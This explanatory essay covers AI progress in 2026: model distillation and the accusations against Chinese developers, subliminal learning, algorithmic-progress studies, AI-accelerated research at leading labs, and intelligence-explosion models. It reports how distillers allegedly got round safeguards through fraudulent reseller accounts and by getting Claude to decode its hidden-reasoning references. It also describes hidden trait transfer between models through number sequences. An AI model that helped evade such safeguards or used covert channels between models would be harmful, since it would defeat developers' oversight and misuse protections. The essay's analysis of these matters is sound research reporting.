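Early results were discouraging. Gudibande and colleagues (2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style, and on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. Gudibande and colleagues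 concluded that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

Two years later, the base models were much better and the teachers' outputs included long reasoning. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated with R1's help. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6% on the AIME. Training on the examples worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of the same size, which scored only 47%.

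This is consistent with the 2023 result. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so s1's training probably brought out abilities that Qwen already had. The weaker student models in Gudibande's study had fewer such abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilled reasoning also improves a student model in biology and cybersecurity, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic is campaigning against unauthorised distillation, so independent replication would be valuable.

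Distillation does not transfer the teacher model's weights, its training code or the method that will produce its successor. It transfers only what the prompts elicit from the teacher, and according to Anthropic it does not transfer the safeguards against misuse.

### The accusations of 2026

American developers say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on an enormous scale. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic published detailed figures the same month. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later wrote to two senators about Alibaba. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of distillation. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based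 Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

| Announced in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, April to June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
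| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | OpenAI | people linked to Moonshot | 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers gained access through resellers that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that it identified the developers from internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

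The later campaigns targeted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw thinking. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and kept some of the answers for training. Anthropic says Alibaba, in addition to collecting Claude's answers, used it to help build training environments and to research new architectures.

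Chinese officials and academics reject the charge. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. In September, after American security agencies warned about the practice, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them.

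The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of building it with outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China answered that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said evidence was lacking, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. Fable 5 had been on sale for only six weeks when Kratsios spoke, so its outputs could have shaped only the last part of K3's training. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer.

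OpenAI's case against Moonshot has a similar weakness. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the attack to the company. Anthropic has described its evidence in much more detail, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

Even if every figure is right, we can't infer from the number of exchanges how much the copying helped. Moonshot's alleged 23 million exchanges are almost 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to pass on R1's reasoning, so they could easily have included enough good material to matter. But distillation also requires a strong base model, which Moonshot had to train itself. Distillation probably shortened the Chinese lag, though nobody outside these companies can estimate by how much.

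### Can differently built AIs trade what they learn?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that two AIs would form their own internal concepts and so could not easily trade what they had learned. Cloud and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this directly in *Subliminal Learning*. They made a teacher model favor owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

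The trait generally passed only when teacher and student started from the same base model. It also passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same initial parameters. According to Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation, if two networks start from the same parameters, a small training step towards the teacher's output on any input also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This does not hold for networks that start from different parameters.

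The hidden channel may work in even fewer cases. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original parameters alone and adjusts a small set of added ones. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Yudkowsky was largely right that one network's internal representations mean little to another, but he was wrong to think this would prevent AIs from trading what they learn. He had thought they would need a special language for this, and human writing has served as one. R1's reasoning improved both Qwen and Llama models because it was written in words and equations, which every language model learns to read.

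### A few large insights or many small ones

On the third test, the best evidence for large insights comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed.

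Most of the improvements gave a gain of less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from moving to the transformer, multiply to 21.7 times, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9 times. The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs (the leading design before the transformer) at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated it to 352 times at 2023 computing budgets.

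The researchers reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times, including a gain of 352 times from the transformer. Because gains multiply, they compared logarithms, which makes the transformer's share log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%. The other large contribution, of 3.7 times, came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla finding that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. Together, the two account for 88% of the total by the same measure.

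This seems to count against Hanson's expectation that progress would come from many small improvements. It also means that steady progress on a graph can come from one old insight that becomes more valuable as budgets grow. But the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated from far smaller models. The study also ran no experiments on training data and doesn't cover reasoning models.

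Both of the large insights came from Google's laboratories. Yudkowsky was right to expect such insights, but Google published them instead of keeping them for itself.

Mertens and colleagues looked for advantages that developers do keep. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and modeled each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing. Multiplying compute by ten added 0.79. Shared progress over the period added 0.69, equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

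Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, developer-specific technique (the "secret sauce") 14–18%, and shared progress only a few percent. Differences between individual models accounted for nearly half. Compute explained much more at the frontier, accounting for 77% of the top model's performance at the start of the period and 88% at the end. The top score rose by about 2.5 in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and private technique 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

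Private technique made more difference to small models. Microsoft got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Some of that technique may not be very private, since the category includes the use of teacher models, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

The study is much less informative about the leaders themselves. Its estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's advantages are positive but so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. The compute figures for many closed models are guesses by outsiders. The study also excludes ten reasoning models, and adding them makes frontier progress depend less on scale, although scale still dominates. Neil Thompson of MIT worked on both this study and Gundlach's, so they are not fully independent.

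*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's finding but suggests another cause. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, in which case they might find other kinds of improvement if that growth stopped. The paper also gives an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute, so even a leader whose AI discovered much better algorithms would have to wait for more chips.

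### Why developers give weights away

Open-weight releases continued through 2026, with Kimi K3 in the summer, Mistral's Large 4 in October and Amazon's Ergo in December. The companies have different reasons for releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Amazon and Alibaba run cloud businesses and can earn money by renting out computers to run a free model. Amazon also pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). For Moonshot and Mistral, free weights attract developers and suit customers who won't send their data to an outside company.

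A follower also loses less by releasing its weights than a leader would, because customers who want the best model will go elsewhere anyway. Open weights are therefore a dependable way to spread slightly older capabilities, but not the newest ones. An open developer that took a clear lead would have a strong reason to stop releasing its weights.

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Mistral's Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up a terabyte of memory, which requires thirteen 80-gigabyte chips. Many companies can afford that, but few individuals can. Training a rival model costs far more.

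### How a leader could close the channels

The leading developers already publish much less than Google did in 2017. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) did not disclose the model's size, training method or data, and cited competition as one reason. Distillation has partly made up for this, but it works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. For now, developers therefore have to defend themselves. They can ban accounts, hide their models' reasoning or, as the American agencies recommend, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

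The surest defense is to keep the model off the market. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected users. This costs the leader sales, and so far competition has led developers to put most strong models on the market within months. But a leader that gained more from using its best model than from selling it could withhold it for longer. Its rivals would then be worse off than DeepSeek was in September 2024, because DeepSeek knew from o1's release that the approach worked.

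## Evidence from inside the leading companies

Rankings of released models leave out the models that developers are using privately. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that a company can use a new model in its own research before outsiders get access to it. This is the strongest case for local progress, because a leader whose private AI speeds up its own research could widen its lead through the recursivity that Yudkowsky stressed.

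### The lead of Claude Mythos Preview

Because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking, Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

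On the old trend, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November, but OpenAI seems to have had one sooner. By 7 August it had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, and it released Astra a month later. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, it had been news in April when Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

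Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in this skill therefore probably lasted no more than five months. Anthropic had hardly any lead in general capability, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about the same that April.

The lead doesn't seem to have compounded either. Only Anthropic and the selected organisations had Mythos Preview for about two months before Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Astra took the top ECI score in September. OpenAI should have found it hard to catch up that soon if private use of Mythos had given Anthropic's research a large and growing advantage. Anthropic has since given selected users newer Mythos models, so its current private lead could be larger than this episode suggests.

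### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Claude's share of the work may also be quite different from its share of the progress, since a company is likely to hand over the easiest work first.

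According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task, and Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

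An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI classifier judged whether each session achieved what the researcher asked for, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so part of the rise may come from people learning which tasks suit the agents. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. The agents did very little high-level planning.

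These success rates are far below what some forecasts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length extrapolated from public benchmarks. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from Google's internal data. Much real research lacks the clear instructions and answers that benchmark tasks have.

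### Are the leaders speeding up faster than everyone else?

An AI that does a quarter of the work might speed up progress a great deal or hardly at all. To find out which, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

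The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

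Anthropic had made a more modest claim in the public version of an August document, which said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic has know-how that its rivals lack, which local progress requires. But a company would probably say this about most of its internal data.

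OpenAI has sped up too. It published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average −log p per token, which language models are trained to reduce, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This suggests that Anthropic was not accelerating alone, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times as fast, since larger training runs also lower log-perplexity.

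The developers behind the leading companies must also have sped up, or copied more. If Anthropic has progressed at 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025, a follower still moving at the old pace of about 14 ECI points a year would have fallen a further 0.9 × 14 × 10/12, or about ten points, behind by August 2026. But the entire gap between Anthropic and the six companies in the second group was then only 5 to 7.5 points. The calculation is rough, because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's and public tests make followers look stronger than they are. Still, if Anthropic's lead had been helping it pull further ahead for ten months, the gap should have been larger.

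In METR's own comparison, including models from all developers lowered the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic is gaining on the rest of the field. METR offers two more mundane explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

The capability gap between two developers is the lag multiplied by the rate of progress, so an analyst who tracks only the lag can miss a growing gap. At 14 ECI points a year, a follower with a four-month lag is 14 × 4/12, or about 4.7 points, behind. If progress speeds up tenfold and the follower still takes four months to reach each level, the gap grows to 47 points, more than twice the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

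At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, a four-month lag equals eight months at the old rate.

The lag could also shrink. AI can speed up some of the work of catching up, such as writing code, designing experiments and reconstructing a rival's method, but it can't easily shorten the wait for new data centers or for access to a model that the leader has withheld. If everything a follower does sped up tenfold, the lag would fall to about 12 days and the gap would stay at 4.7 points. If only half of it sped up, the lag would be 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 months, which would represent 22 months of progress at the old rate.

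Followers start with an advantage because they know which approaches have worked. A leader can reduce that advantage by keeping its models and results secret, so secrecy matters more as research gets faster.

### Could better software keep speeding itself up?

Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, have modeled what would happen if AI did all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, the answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

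With fixed hardware, doubling software efficiency doubles AI research effort. If r is above 1, this extra effort more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, that is about 11% less time. With r at 0.8, it is about 19% more, and the acceleration fades. The threshold r = 1 corresponds to Yudkowsky's k = 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures depend heavily on guesses about r and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

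The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes a scenario, used in 2024 interviews with five AI researchers, in which each researcher has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. That gives 900 times as much thinking, while computing for experiments grows at its usual rate. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, and the copies can't shorten the wait, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/900), or just under two. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the time, the factor is almost ten.

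OpenAI's experience in August suggests that chips are already scarce. After security restrictions made Astra harder to use, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models, so they evidently had plenty of experiments that they had lacked the chips to run.

Davidson replies that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so the same chips can run more of them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Nobody has yet tested a large speed-up, and a limit that doesn't matter at twice the old pace could still keep progress from reaching ten times the old pace.

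The answer affects how local progress is, as well as how fast. A loop that runs on software alone needs nothing from outside suppliers, so one company could run it in secret. But if compute is the limit, the leader has to keep buying chips in the same market as its rivals.

Developers do not disclose their shares of the world's training compute, so it's hard to say how concentrated it is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the cost of computing tends to concentrate economic power in AI, but told Fortune (2026) that this was very different from expecting only one or a few companies to exist. Revenue may create a feedback loop, because a better model earns money that buys more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. That loop helped Anthropic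 overtake OpenAI on several rankings, so it has not always favored the company that was ahead.

### Selling the best tools

Hanson's imaginary UberTool kept its main improvements for its own toolmakers, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell theirs, and a rival's engineers can use them to write code and run experiments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the public models are rapidly getting better at skills useful for AI research. Each release therefore also speeds up research at other companies. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

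This is a strong reply, but buying the tools is not as good as owning them. OpenAI's median researcher recently used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A rival would pay that price for the same use of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running them. Chinese developers cannot officially buy Claude at all.

The reply also fails whenever a company uses a model that it won't sell. Anthropic used Mythos Preview but wouldn't sell it to anyone outside the selected organisations, and to that extent it resembled UberTool.

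Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei also set a rule, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), that Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research into better capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. He compares it to a "control rod", which fits Yudkowsky's picture of self-improvement as a nuclear chain reaction.

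The wait would slow the leader only a little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In the group's model, the pretraining delay has an effect of only two or three days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. These delays are short because researchers keep using their previous AI model, which is assumed to be only slightly worse. If each new model were a large jump over the last, losing it for two weeks would slow them much more.

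By the same reasoning, using a model two weeks before its rivals gives a company only a limited advantage. A head start of several months, like the one Anthropic had over the public with Mythos Preview, is worth more, but only to the extent that rivals lack a similar model.

Anthropic's willingness to wait is also weak evidence that it doesn't think the race has reached Yudkowsky's local extreme, where a rival seven days behind can never catch up. A company that believed it had would expect to lose the race by waiting 14 days, unless its rivals agreed to wait too.
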